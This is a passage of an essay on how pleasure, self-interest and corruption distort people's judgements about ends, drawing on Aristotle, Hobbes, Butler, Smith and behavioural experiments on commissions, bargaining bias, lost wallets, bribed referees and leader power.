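# How far human judgement about what to want can be trusted: corruption, pleasure and self-interest

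## Judging what is worth wanting

When people decide how to act, they judge both how to get something and whether it is worth getting. A violinist may be wrong about which teacher will improve her fastest. Most people suppose she may also be wrong about whether mastering the violin is worth the friendships she drops for it. Philosophers call something a person wants for its own sake an end, and something a person wants for what it leads to a means. A judgement about ends is a view about what is worth wanting.

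People have long doubted how far such judgements can be trusted. Greek moralists blamed pleasure, later political writers blamed self-interest, and psychologists and economists have since tried to measure the effects of both. The question now also has practical importance because people have begun to give goals to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and a system that faithfully pursues its goal will do so even if someone chose that goal badly.

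Many influences, such as experience and good arguments, affect a judgement about ends without distorting it. An influence distorts a judgement when it affects it for reasons unconnected with whether the end is worth wanting, though the distorted judgement can still happen to be right.

### Ends and means

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, his treatise of about 350 BC on character and the good life, Aristotle observes that people want many things for the sake of something else. They make bridles for horsemanship, practise horsemanship for war, and fight wars for victory. He thinks the chain must end in something wanted for itself, because if people chose everything for the sake of something else, their desire would be empty. Wealth is a poor candidate for that final end because it is useful for getting other things, so a person who piles up money with no further aim has mistaken a means for an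 end.

People can be skilled at achieving their goals and still choose bad ones. Aristotle observes that a clever bad man may calculate correctly, get exactly what he aimed for, and in doing so bring a great evil on himself.

Aristotle also says that people deliberate only about means. This raises a difficulty, because if it holds generally, nobody reasons about ends. He says a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. But in all his examples, the person's role has already settled the end. A doctor off duty can still ask how much of her life to devote to other people's health. On his account, the sense of what matters that she brings to that question would come more from upbringing and habit than from argument, which may be why he worries so much about what can spoil it.

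### Knowing better and doing worse

People usually want what they judge worth wanting, so the difference between wanting and judging is easy to miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) describes an imaginary case from the philosopher Michael Bratman, in which a man called Sam is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine, although he has to be up early with a clear head. When a friend assumes that he must think drinking best, Sam replies, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." An economist who ranked Sam's options by what he picks (his revealed preference) would put drinking first, although Sam says he ranks it second (his stated preference).

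Sam's condition is usually called weakness of will, though older writers call it incontinence or akrasia. Donald Davidson defined it in 1970 as doing *b* intentionally while believing that another action, *a*, is open to one and judging that, all things considered, *a* would be better.

Plato's Socrates denied that this ever happens. So, in effect, did the twentieth-century moral philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that anyone who sincerely thinks he ought to do a thing does it if he can. Either Sam is unable to stop, then, or he does not mean what he says. Davidson traced the attraction of such denials to two principles:

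- If someone wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes himself free to do either, he will do *a* if he intentionally does either.
- If someone judges that *a* would be better than *b*, he wants to do *a* more than *b*.

Together they seem to rule out knowingly taking the worse option. Davidson kept both by distinguishing the judgement that *a* is better "all things considered" from the unconditional conclusion that *a* is better. The first is relative to the reasons a person has surveyed, just as a detective can say that the evidence so far points to the colonel without concluding that the colonel did it. The weak-willed person makes the first judgement but acts against it without reaching the second.

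Sam's case is a problem for this solution because he seems to have drawn the flat conclusion too. Alfred Mele's proposal in effect drops the second principle. On his view, how strongly a person wants something can differ from how highly he rates it, and people often want rewards that seem close at hand more than their rating of them warrants. Rowland Stout, in *Acting against your better judgement* (2021), instead finds two judgements in such a person, one from the perspective he actually occupies and one from the perspective he thinks he ought to occupy. Mele's account fits Sam more simply, but the looser the tie between judging and wanting, the harder it becomes to tell weakness from compulsion.

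Someone whose judgement is itself mistaken has a different problem. Huckleberry Finn thinks he ought to hand over his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, because Jim is Miss Watson's property, but he cannot bring himself to do it. By Davidson's definition Huck is weak-willed, yet a stronger will would have made him act worse, since the fault lay in his view of what mattered. In Nomy Arpaly's example, Emily has always thought it best to finish a doctorate in chemistry. Whenever she reconsiders, she discounts her growing restlessness and sadness and concludes that she should carry on. If she quits on impulse, she acts against her judgement but does what she has good reason to do. Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily's reasoning is still defective, however well things turn out, because she flouts her own conclusion. That may be right, but the objection concerns the step from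 judgement to action and leaves open whether the judgement deserved to be followed.

Aristotle draws a similar distinction. He records the common opinion that the incontinent man knows that what he does is bad and does it out of passion, whereas his own view is that vice destroys a person's grasp of the end. Weakness of will is therefore not by itself evidence that people judge ends badly, and Sam, for example, judges his evening quite well.

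### What would make the judgement correct

A way of judging is reliable if it tends to give correct answers, so assessing its reliability requires a standard of correctness. There are three main candidates for that standard when the judgements are about ends, and "mistake" means something different under each.

One view is that some ends are good regardless of what anyone wants. Friendship, for example, would be worth wanting even among people who no longer wanted it. If so, a mistake about which ends are good is a false belief like any other, and a whole society can share it.

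Another view is that a person's own desires determine which ends are worth having for her. This leaves much less room for error. She can misread what she wants, choose means that defeat it, or want things she cannot have together. But once she is clear that she wants something for itself, on this view she cannot be wrong that it is worth having for her. Thomas Hobbes comes close to this view in *Leviathan* (1651), when he denies that there is any greatest good of the kind the old moral philosophers wrote about and describes happiness as a continual progress of desire from one object to the next.

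The remaining candidate is what people would want under better conditions, for instance if they knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. Informed-desire theories are the best-known version. On this view, someone is mistaken when what she wants now differs from what she would want under those conditions, so which desires count as mistaken depends heavily on which conditions count as better.

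Aristotle remarks that the same man will call health happiness when he is ill and wealth happiness when he is poor. If the good does not vary with his circumstances, he was wrong at least once. If his desires determine what is good, he may have been right both times, because his desires had changed. If the standard is what he would want under better conditions, the right answer is the one he would give with both illness and poverty vividly in mind, which might be neither health nor wealth.

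Aristotle considers two accounts of what people wish for and finds a problem with each. If people wish for what is good, then a man who chooses badly does not really wish for the thing he wishes for, which sounds absurd. If people wish for whatever appears good to them, then wishing has no natural object, and contrary things are good for different people. His solution is to make the good person the measure, as a healthy body is the measure of what is wholesome or bitter. The good person "judges each class of things rightly", and the truth appears to him.

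That answer draws on both the first standard and the third. The good man may detect what is worth wanting independently of him, or a thing may be worth wanting because he would want it, in which case his character supplies the better conditions. Aristotle's talk of truth favours the first reading. On either reading, somebody has to identify the good man before knowing which ends are good, and Aristotle does not explain here how to do that.

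The choice of standard also affects what counts as distortion. Suppose a woman comes to want a life of ease because she has found ease pleasant. If her own desires are the standard, the pleasure has changed what is good for her rather than misled her about it. If some ends are good whether or not she wants them, the pleasure may have misled her. A claim that people are unreliable about ends is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the standard.

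### The angles of a triangle

Two writers nearly two thousand years apart used the same example from geometry to argue that judgements about ends are easier to distort than most. In book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that pleasure and pain ruin judgements about what to do but do not affect others, such as the judgement that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles. An action starts from the end a person has in view, and someone spoiled by pleasure or pain no longer sees that end, or sees no reason to choose anything for its sake. Aristotle even explains the Greek word for temperance, *sophrosune*, as meaning that it preserves practical wisdom.

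Aristotle has reasons for singling out pleasure. As he points out in book II, it accompanies everything people choose, including what is noble and what is advantageous. People have known it since infancy, and they measure their actions by it to varying degrees. His main reason is that pleasure appears good even when it is not.

Hobbes emphasizes self-interest. In the dedication to *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* (1640), he says that mathematics is free of controversy because it compares only figures and motion, where the truth does not conflict with people's interests. Writing about justice and policy affects their rights and profit, so they reject reasoning that goes against them. In *Leviathan* (1651), he adds that people endlessly dispute right and wrong, in writing and by force, but don't dispute geometry because the truth there "crosses no man's ambition, profit, or lust".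 He has no doubt that if the theorem about the three angles of a triangle had threatened a ruler's right to rule, the ruler would have burned the geometry books as far as he was able.

The two explanations differ more than their shared example suggests. For Aristotle, the weakness lies in the kind of judgement, because views about what to do depend on seeing an end, and pleasure can hide ends but not theorems. For Hobbes, people judge geometry well only because nobody's income depends on it. He should therefore expect people to misjudge plain matters of fact too, wherever they stand to lose. Whether a tannery is poisoning a river is a question of chemistry, for example, but its owner has a strong motive to get it wrong. Hobbes should also expect people to judge ends calmly when they have nothing at stake.

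Hobbes's example also conflates believing what suits one's interests with stopping other people from forming their own judgements. A ruler who burns geometry books may know quite well that the theorem is true and still stop others from judging it for themselves. The two failures call for different remedies.

Inexperience, as well as distortion, might explain why people do better at geometry than at judging what to want. Aristotle notes that young men become good mathematicians, but nobody expects practical wisdom of them, because it requires familiarity with particular cases and they have not lived long enough to acquire it. Inexperience would produce bad judgements about ends even in someone unaffected by pleasure or gain. Neither writer measured anything, so their observations cannot show how much of the error comes from distortion and how much from inexperience.

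### A town budget

An invented case helps separate the sources of error. An official in a small town has a million pounds left once the town has met its legal duties, and she must decide what the money is for. She could aim at the residents' health and pay for a clinic, or aim at a livelier town and pay for a riverside square. In this example, health is the better end, by whichever standard one prefers, and she chooses the square.

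She may have made an honest mistake. She has always been well, has never spent a morning in a waiting room with a sick child, and underrates what illness does to a life. Her mistake comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from any influence that has distorted her judgement, and a month of visits to patients might change her mind.

Or she owns a house beside the river. Nobody has offered her anything, and she believes she is thinking only of the town. Yet every argument for the square seems to her a little stronger than it is, and the arguments for the clinic seem to need more evidence. Self-interest, or concern for one's own advantage, would be fine if she were spending her own savings. It distorts her judgement here because she is supposed to be judging what is good for the town.

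In another version, a developer pays her to approve the square. This is corruption in the sense of turning a public role away from the ends it should serve. The payment changes her decision, but it need not distort her judgement, at least at first. She may still know that the town needs the clinic more, and would say so if it were safe.

Finally, she may be following what is pleasant. Work on the square involves sketches, site visits with architects and an opening day with a band, while work on the clinic involves long meetings about staffing and letters from unhappy families. If she knows that the clinic matters more and drifts towards the square anyway, she is weak-willed, like Sam. If the pleasure of the work has made the square look like the better end, she is in the condition Aristotle describes, and pleasure has corrupted her judgement as well as her conduct.

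The four versions differ in what would have to change for her to choose the clinic: what she knows, where her house stands, who pays her, or which meetings she enjoys. The town council sees only the decision, so it cannot easily test which version is true. It also cannot infer from her motive that she chose wrongly. If we don't assume that health is the better end, the square might be the right choice even though she owns the house or took the money. On the view that desires settle the matter, the residents' desires are presumably the ones that count for a public budget, and they may want a square. She would then have betrayed her office by taking the bribe, even though the square was the right choice.

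Asking the official with the house by the river about her motives would help less than one might hope. She would sincerely say that she had thought only of the town, whereas the official who took the money knows that she is hiding something.

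## How self-interest bends judgement about ends

Moralists described self-deception like that of the official with the house by the river long before psychologists and economists produced something similar in the laboratory. The experiments mostly used small sums of money and judgements simpler than the official's.

### Self-interest, selfishness and egoism

Self-interest differs from selfishness. A man who sees a dentist about a sore tooth acts from self-interest but isn't selfish. He becomes selfish if he pushes in front of a child with a worse toothache, because he gives his own advantage more weight than it deserves against someone else's. *Altruism Versus Self-Interest* observes that moral philosophers from Kant to Thomas Nagel have typically treated concern for one's own interests as lying outside morality. Placing it outside morality is a milder charge than calling it immoral, and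 neither charge implies that self-interest impairs a person's judgement.

Psychological egoism is the claim that people do everything ultimately for their own sake. On this view, a nurse who sits up with a dying patient really wants the satisfaction of helping, or relief from guilt. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, gave the best-known reply in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). On his account, helping the patient satisfies the nurse only because she already wants him to be helped, much as a meal satisfies a person who is already hungry.

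Butler's reply shows that "she helped for the enjoyment" doesn't follow from "she enjoyed helping". It doesn't refute egoism altogether, because the desire that comes before the enjoyment might itself serve some further advantage. The nurse might want patients comforted because she hopes that someone will one day comfort her. Whether every motive is self-interested in this way is a question of fact, but the claim is very hard to test because an egoist can always suppose a hidden benefit.

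Ethical egoism is the view that people ought to pursue their own good. Someone can accept it and reject psychological egoism if he thinks that people often sacrifice themselves for others and are foolish to do so. If ethical egoism is true, the rising value of the official's house is a good reason for her to choose the square, and her interest in the house does not by itself distort her judgement. She could still judge badly, for instance by overrating what the extra money would do for her life.

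Psychological egoism concerns why people act, so it has limited bearing on her case. An official with wholly selfish motives could still see that the town needs the clinic more. The experiments on self-interest do not depend on either form of egoism. They require only participants who want to gain something and also want to think well of themselves.

### Butler and Smith on self-deceit

Butler's sermon on self-deceit takes as its text the biblical story of King David, who had slept with Uriah's wife and then arranged for Uriah to die in battle. The prophet Nathan told David about a rich man who seized a poor man's only lamb to feed a guest. David was furious and declared that the rich man deserved to die. Nathan answered that David was that man. The story interested Butler because David plainly knew right from wrong and applied his standards severely to a stranger, but had not applied them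 to himself.

David's crimes were flagrant, which makes his blindness to them extreme. Butler thought self-deceit is easier where a duty has no exact limits. A thief knows he has stolen something, but no sum given to the poor is obviously enough, so a mean man can always think himself generous. Butler called such cases "the very province of self-deceit". Deciding how to spend a town's surplus seems to be one of them, since an official may lawfully spend it on almost anything.

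Adam Smith observed in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that people examine their own conduct on two occasions, and that self-deceit interferes with both. When they are about to act, passion makes their own concerns look larger than they would to an impartial spectator. Afterwards, when the passion has cooled, they could see their conduct clearly, but they avoid doing so because they find it disagreeable to think badly of themselves. Smith blamed this self-deceit for "half the disorders of human life". He thought people partly make up for it by forming general rules. They see conduct in others that disgusts them and resolve never to behave that way, and the rule later helps them resist when passion tempts them to make an exception.

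Both writers assume that people judge others better than they judge themselves, and Smith's remedy depends on that assumption. Smith also adds a second motive to gain, the wish to think well of oneself. He argues that this wish often makes people less honest, because it gives them a reason to avoid examining their own conduct.

### Only as far as reason permits

People engage in what psychologists call motivated reasoning when they weigh evidence and arguments to reach a conclusion they would like to be true. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the social psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) proposed that people who want a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and draw the conclusion only if they succeed. In her account, they search their memories for beliefs and rules that support it, and may combine what they find into new beliefs that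 support it further.

A student who wants to believe she will do well at university recalls her past successes more readily than her failures. She may also come up with a theory of why her personality suits academic life. Everything she recalls may be true, but she doesn't notice that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind, perhaps enough to justify the opposite conclusion. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from two other psychologists, calls this an "illusion of objectivity".

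Because people need a justification for their beliefs, they can believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", as Kunda puts it, and strong arguments often force them to accept unwelcome conclusions. If she is right, a person's interests should affect their judgement most where the evidence is mixed, and much less where nobody could make a respectable case for the convenient answer. This prediction is close to Butler's remark about duties without exact limits, and experiments can test it.

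Kunda was writing after a long dispute over motivated reasoning. Critics in the 1970s had argued that people's existing beliefs could explain every supposed case of it. For example, a student who has usually done well has good reason to expect success, whether or not she wants it. To answer the critics, an experimenter needs to assign people at random to groups, so that the groups start with the same beliefs on average and differ only in what they stand to gain.

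Wanting to be accurate reduces only some biases. In studies that Kunda reviews, people who expected to have to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. Other biases persisted, and in one experiment people who expected to justify themselves gave more weight to irrelevant information. Having to justify a judgement reduced bias only when people learned of this before seeing the evidence, not after. So the bias seems to enter while people are taking in the evidence.

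### An adviser's commission

*Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) used the same difference in timing to study self-interest in financial advice. Advisers recommended one of two investments to a client. Investment A paid $2 or $4 with even odds, and the adviser earned a $1 commission for recommending it. Some advisers learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments, while others learned about it only after evaluating them privately.

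With even odds, an investment's expected payoff is the average of its two possible payoffs. For A, that is (2 + 4) ÷ 2, or $3. The experimenters varied investment B, but its expected payoff was always higher than A's.

| B pays, with even odds | Expected payoff of B | Expected payoff of A | Recommended A, knowing of the commission first | Recommended A, learning of it after evaluating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
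| $1 or $7 | $4 | $3 | over 60% | 33% |
| $2 or $6 | $4 | $3 | 53% | 25% |
| $5 or $7 | $6 | $3 | about 30% | about 30% |

When B pays $1 or $7, an honest adviser can make a case for A. The client is sure of at least $2 from A, whereas B might leave her with $1, so a cautious client could reasonably prefer A. When B pays $2 or $6, that case is much weaker. B's lower payoff is the same as A's and its higher payoff is better, so A's only advantage is that its payoffs are closer together. When B pays $5 or $7, there is no case for A, because even B's lower payoff is more than A can ever pay.

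Learning about the $1 commission before judging the options raised the share of advisers recommending A by more than 25 percentage points in the first version and by 28 in the second. Greed alone cannot explain this, because all the advisers knew about the commission by the time they made a recommendation, and it was worth the same to each of them. Nor can a sincere preference for safety, which should be equally common in both groups. Self-deception would explain the difference. An adviser who knows about the commission while she is still deciding can give B's risk a little more weight, whereas one who has already concluded that B is better would have to knowingly overrule her own judgement.

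Some advisers probably took the dollar knowingly. About 30% recommended A even when B was better whatever happened. A few of them may have misunderstood the task, but greed is the obvious explanation for the rest. The experiment suggests that open greed and self-deception both occur, and that only self-deception depends on when people learn what they stand to gain.

The figures could also be explained without self-deception. Perhaps people dislike going back on an opinion they have formed, while those who hear about the dollar first take it knowingly. If so, advisers who heard about it first should also have taken it when B paid $5 or $7, but most of them did not. Their consciences may have stopped them, since bad advice costs the client $3 on average in that version and only $1 in the others.

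The online replications help to decide between these explanations because they measured what advisers believed about the investments and what they would choose for themselves. Gneezy and colleagues report that learning about the commission first affected both. An adviser who knowingly gives a client bad advice has no reason to pick the worse investment with her own money. The commission apparently changed what these advisers thought of the investments as well as what they said about them. This finding is also a reason to let people evaluate their options before they know what they stand to gain.

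### Two sides of a motorcycle accident

The other well-known series of experiments concerns a lawsuit. The economists Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Colin Camerer and the legal scholar Samuel Issacharoff reported an early version in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). A motorcyclist is suing a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. Two people, playing the plaintiff and the defendant, read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knows that the other has read them. Each then guesses how much a judge awarded the plaintiff on the same evidence, and says what settlement a neutral third party would think fair.

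The plaintiff and defendant have half an hour to settle, and every five minutes without agreement costs each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they fail, the judge's award of $30,560 takes effect. In the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, Autor (2006) reports that every $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar. Participants earned an extra dollar if their guess came within $5,000 of the award, so a plaintiff who inflated her guess to sound tough would have lost money.

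Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the testimony, and others only after they had read it and made both judgements. Pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle more often. Autor points out that knowing the roles early no longer seemed to matter once the analysis accounted for differences in how the two sides saw the case. This is what we would expect if knowing their roles made pairs less likely to settle by changing how they read the testimony.

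Readers have good reason to want any single experiment of this kind replicated. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 published findings, of which only 151 (55%) replicated in the original pattern. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the lawsuit experiment in a computer laboratory and got results largely in line with the original.

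The bias was large in the earlier experiments, with plaintiffs' guesses about the award averaging almost twice the defendants'. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff then ran the case with 98 business students, whose bargaining counted towards their grades. In the 26 pairs who bargained in the ordinary way, the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by $21,783 on average, more than two-thirds of the award. In the other 23 pairs, each student first had to list the weaknesses of their own case, and the average gap was $4,676.

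The students who had listed weaknesses also settled more easily. Only one of their pairs (4%) failed to agree, compared with nine of the others (35%). With so few pairs, the exact percentages don't mean much, and some students may have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see. But the result fits Kunda's account well. The weaknesses were already in the 27 pages, and the students gave them proper weight only when they had to write them down. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, likewise trace the bias to selective evaluation of the evidence.

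Simply telling people about the bias did not help. Babcock and colleagues report that participants who had heard about it expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think themselves immune. Butler described a similar failing in David, who condemned another man's wrong without recognising his own.

Self-interest may not have been the whole cause. A plaintiff in this experiment has money or marks at stake, but she has also taken a side, which may be enough to bias her judgement. Babcock and colleagues describe a 1954 study in which students from Princeton and Dartmouth counted the infractions in a rough football match between the two universities. Students from each university counted more infractions by the other team than that team's own students did, though they had no money at stake. Similarly, according to Stark and Milyavsky, earlier research finds that lawyers and law students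 who represent a client tend to be overconfident about the outcome and to judge fairness in a self-serving way. The commission experiment isolates self-interest better because its advisers had no side to take until someone paid them.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. Babcock and Loewenstein describe a study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which also found self-serving views of fairness. The researchers asked negotiators which other school districts were fair comparisons. A union that names districts that pay teachers well may believe the comparison is fair or may just be bargaining, and Autor lists such strategic answers among the study's limitations.

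### Facts, fairness and ends

The Texas judge's award is a matter of fact. The students' errors about it support what Hobbes's explanation implied, that people will misjudge plain facts as well as values when they stand to lose from the truth.

Whether a settlement is fair is a question of value, but here it concerns how to divide money that both sides already want. Babcock and colleagues describe a simpler experiment from 1979. Participants imagined that two people had done the same task, one for seven hours and the other for ten, and that the seven-hour worker had been paid $25. On average, participants told to think of themselves as the ten-hour worker thought ten hours deserved $35.24, while those told to think of themselves as the seven-hour worker said $30.29.

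Equal hourly pay would come to $35.71, and equal pay per person to $25. The first group's answer is close to equal hourly pay, while the second group's is about halfway between the two rules. Both rules are respectable, which may be why people could lean towards the one that favoured them without feeling that they were cheating. They disagreed about how to apply fairness, and nobody had to decide whether money mattered more than fairness.

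The advisers in *Bribing the Self* come somewhat closer to judging ends. Their client's end is fixed, since she wants money, but how much safety is worth to her is partly a question of value, and the commission seems to have affected their judgement of that. Still, none of these experiments tested how people judge what is worth wanting for its own sake.

One argument for extending the findings to ends is that ends leave even more room for justification. Nobody can look up the right end the way the experimenters could look up the judge's award, and a thoughtful person can make a decent case for many different ends. If motivated reasoning is limited mainly by a lack of good arguments, it should distort judgements about ends more than judgements about motorcycle accidents.

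The counterargument is that people can often reach the conclusion they want without changing their ends. The official can go on believing that a healthy town matters more than a lively one, and persuade herself that the square will improve health because people will walk there and meet their neighbours. She then doesn't have to change how she sees herself. Reasoning this way for years might change a person's ends, but an hour-long experiment cannot show that. So the laboratory evidence makes it plausible that self-interest bends judgements about ends, but gives little idea of how often it does so directly.

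### Lost wallets and the reputation of self-interest

The best-known evidence against the view that people generally follow their interests and make up the reasons afterwards comes from a study by Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal, David Tannenbaum and Christian Zünd. Schneier (2019) reprinted its abstract in *Research on Human Honesty*. The researchers handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at institutions in 355 cities in 40 countries, and recorded whether the people who received them contacted the owner. According to Scientific American, the wallets were clear plastic and held a key, a shopping list, three business cards and either no money or the local equivalent of $13.45.

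People reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. According to the University of Michigan, money raised the reporting rate in 38 of the 40 countries, and the rate was 72% when the wallet held a large sum. The University of Zurich mentions a survey in which many academic economists and members of the public expected people to be less likely to return wallets with a lot of money.

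People seem to have had two motives for returning the wallets. The researchers also tried wallets without the key, which is useful only to its owner, and PBS's *Humans are surprisingly honest when it comes to returning lost wallets* reports that people were more likely to get in touch when the key was there. That suggests some concern for the owner. But concern about the key doesn't explain why money raised the rate further. The researchers point to self-image as the reason, since keeping a wallet full of cash makes a person feel like a thief.

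Smith blamed self-deceit on the wish to think well of oneself, but here the same wish made people more honest. Kunda's account suggests why. A hotel clerk who ignores a wallet with no cash can tell himself that the owner won't miss it. He has no such excuse when the wallet holds a stranger's cash and business card, much as the advisers had none when B paid $5 or $7. The study is therefore good evidence against the view that people take whatever they can, but weak evidence against motivated reasoning, which depends on an ambiguity that the cash removed. The study also didn't test people who find a wallet in the street, with no colleague or customer nearby.

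In 1998 the psychologist Dale Miller and his co-author Rebecca Ratner reported that people overestimate how far self-interest determines what others think and do. Lyu, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, repeated two of their studies with about 800 people in the United States and about 800 in Britain. In both countries participants overestimated how much a payment would affect other people's willingness to give blood. The error was nearly 0.6 of a standard deviation, which is moderate by the usual conventions. It was rather larger when participants estimated how far people's views on smoking policy depend on whether those people smoke.

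Miller (2001), in *The norm of self-interest*, traces the mistake to a norm in Western cultures that self-interest is and ought to be a powerful motive. The norm leads people to act and speak as though they care more about their material interests than they do. For example, a man who likes helping at the food bank might say that he does it to get out of the house. His friends believe him and become a little surer that everyone is self-interested. Ylikoski (2022), in *Understanding the norm of self-interest*, describes Miller's target as a widely accepted, pseudo-scientific folk theory. If Miller is right, people's statements about their own selfish motives are poor evidence for psychological egoism, because the norm would lead them to talk that way even if egoism were false.

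None of this shows that self-interest is weak. Lyu and colleagues call it a central driver of attitudes and behaviour, although they note that people also vote against their financial interests. A clerk who returns a lost wallet might still misread the evidence in his own lawsuit, since people can act honestly without judging impartially. People seem to overestimate how greedy others are and underestimate the bias in their own judgement. If the official's neighbours found out about her house by the river, they would probably be too sure that it explained her choice, while she would probably be too sure that it had no influence.

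## How corruption changes what people aim at

The official who takes a developer's money to approve the riverside square is corrupt in the most familiar sense. People also say that power corrupts, meaning that holding office can change an official even if nobody has bribed her. Moralists also call a person's character corrupt when she can no longer tell which ends are worth pursuing, and this may be true of someone who has never held office or taken a bribe.

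In all these senses of corruption, something has turned away from the ends it should serve. The remedy depends on whether the person's judgement has turned away from them too. An official who is bribed to choose a new square over a clinic, but still thinks the town needs the clinic, will presumably choose the clinic once the payments stop. If she has come to believe that the square is the better end, stopping the payments may not be enough.

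### Bribing a referee

Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen (2016), in *Bribery*, set up a contest in which students could bribe the judge. They divided students in San Diego into groups of two workers and one referee. The workers each had ten minutes to write a joke about economists, and the referee picked the better joke. The winner received $10. Each worker could add up to $5 to the envelope that carried their joke to the referee. The groups then played a second round with jokes about psychologists.

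In one version of the game, the referee kept the winner's bribe and returned the loser's, so she earned most by choosing whoever had paid more. In another, she kept both bribes whatever she decided. If referees reward generous workers out of gratitude, a higher bribe should improve a worker's chance of winning in both versions. If referees are greedy, it should do so only in the first, where their choice affects how much they keep.

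To find out which joke in each pair was better, the researchers asked 752 other people to judge the jokes without telling them about the bribes. They counted a joke as better only if at least 65% of raters preferred it. In more than a third of the pairs, neither joke reached that threshold. The table includes three further versions of the game.

| What the referee judged and kept | Higher bribe won | Better work won |
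|---|---|---|
| Jokes; kept only the winner's bribe | 86% | 57% |
| Jokes; kept both bribes | 64% | 90% |
| Jokes; could keep only the winner's bribe, but started with $20 instead of $5 | 88% | 44% |
| A colour-naming test; kept only the winner's bribe | 76% | 83% |
| Nothing to judge; kept both bribes | 94% | – |

The better joke won little more often than chance when referees kept only the winner's bribe, but it nearly always won when they kept both bribes. When the bribes were equal, referees in both versions picked the better joke roughly 80% of the time, so the two groups were about equally good at recognising a funny joke.

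Greed explains this pattern better than gratitude does. But the evidence is too thin to conclude that gratitude had no effect, because each of the main versions had only 20 referees, and workers seldom bribed a referee who would keep everything anyway. In the version with nothing to judge, where referees simply named a winner, they named the worker who had paid more 94% of the time, so they did like to repay generosity. They apparently stopped doing so when it meant passing over a better joke, though they would still pass one over out of greed.

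The difference matters for preventing bribery. Moving staff between posts can break up friendly exchanges of favours, but Gneezy and colleagues argue that audits and penalties are likely to work better against greed. Paying the referees more at the start did not help in their experiment. Those who started with $20 refused the winner's bribe only 7.5% of the time. The researchers found similar results in a further experiment at a market in Shillong, in north-east India, where people are more used to bribery than the students in San Diego.

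The researchers also asked the referees to rate each joke out of ten, and compared their ratings with those of the outside raters. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the correlation was 0.51 among referees who kept both bribes. Among those who kept only the winner's, it was 0.15, too low to distinguish from chance. Referees earned nothing by giving false ratings, so the money may have made the joke with the larger bribe seem funnier. Or they may have chosen the money first and then adjusted their ratings to justify the choice. They gave ratings and verdicts in the same five minutes, so these explanations are hard to separate. The advisers who picked the worse investment for themselves after hearing about a commission are better evidence that payment can change what people think.

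The colour-naming test provides some indirect evidence. Workers named the colours in which words appeared, and the referee could count the correct answers as dots on the score sheet. She had as much to gain from the higher bribe as a referee judging jokes, yet the better worker won 83% of the time. The bribe swayed referees less where they would have found it harder to persuade themselves that the worse performance was better, as Kunda's account would predict.

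Even a referee who talked herself into liking a bad joke could still believe that the contest's purpose was to reward the funnier joke. A bribe therefore comes closest to buying a judgement about ends when the decision itself is about what to aim at, as in the choice between the clinic and the square.

### Putting people in charge

The nineteenth-century historian Lord Acton wrote that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely". Observing people in office cannot easily test this, because those who want to enrich themselves may be the keenest to gain office. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues avoided this problem in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* by choosing leaders at random. They defined corruption as the use of power for personal gain against accepted norms, and they increased leaders' power by giving them more followers or more options.

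In the first experiment, 162 students at a Swiss business school each acted as a leader and decided once how to pay themselves and their followers, who were in the same room but did not know which leader was theirs. A leader could keep the default payments, give up 10 points so that a follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 points while the followers lost 60. Some leaders could also take an extra 150 points while the followers lost 180. Taking extra points always reduced the group's total.

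Leaders with one follower and three options had an estimated 39% chance of taking extra points. The chance was 61% for leaders with three followers and three options, 59% for those with one follower and four options, and 78% for those with three followers and four options.

The second experiment tested whether leaders would break a standard they had accepted. Before anyone knew who would lead, Bendahan and colleagues asked participants what a responsible leader should do. About 81% favoured the default payments, 16% the more generous option and 3% the selfish one. The researchers told everyone these results. The 168 leaders then made five decisions in each of three stages. All began with one follower. A randomly chosen 72 received two more followers in the second stage and the 150-point option in the third.

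Among leaders who had not recommended the selfish option, 47% of those whose power stayed the same avoided it throughout the last two stages, compared with 19% of those who gained power. The leaders earned about $59 on average, so they had more at stake than participants in many experiments of this kind.

It is less certain that power itself made the difference, because extra followers also spread the harm. When a leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60, whereas three followers lost only 20 each. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made selfishness feel less harmful. The fourth option also tripled what a leader could gain. Among leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when they got more followers, a change just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It then rose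 to 39% when they got the fourth option. Among leaders who did not gain power, it stayed between 13% and 15%.

Much of the increase may therefore have been a response to a larger temptation. That would still support a practical version of Acton's warning, since powerful offices usually bring larger temptations. But a person can give in to a larger temptation without changing her mind about anything.

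The researchers' own model of a leader treats power in much this way. It can be written as:

satisfaction = *L* + *lx* − *c*(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0)

Here *L* is the leader's starting pay, *x* measures how far she shifts the payments in her own favour, and *l* is what she gains from each unit of *x*. The norm permits her to raise *x* up to *n*. Until then, the last term is zero and she feels no discomfort. Beyond *n*, each further unit causes her *c*(*p*) of discomfort, which Bendahan and colleagues assume shrinks as her power, *p*, grows. She breaks the norm if *l* is greater than *c*(*p*).

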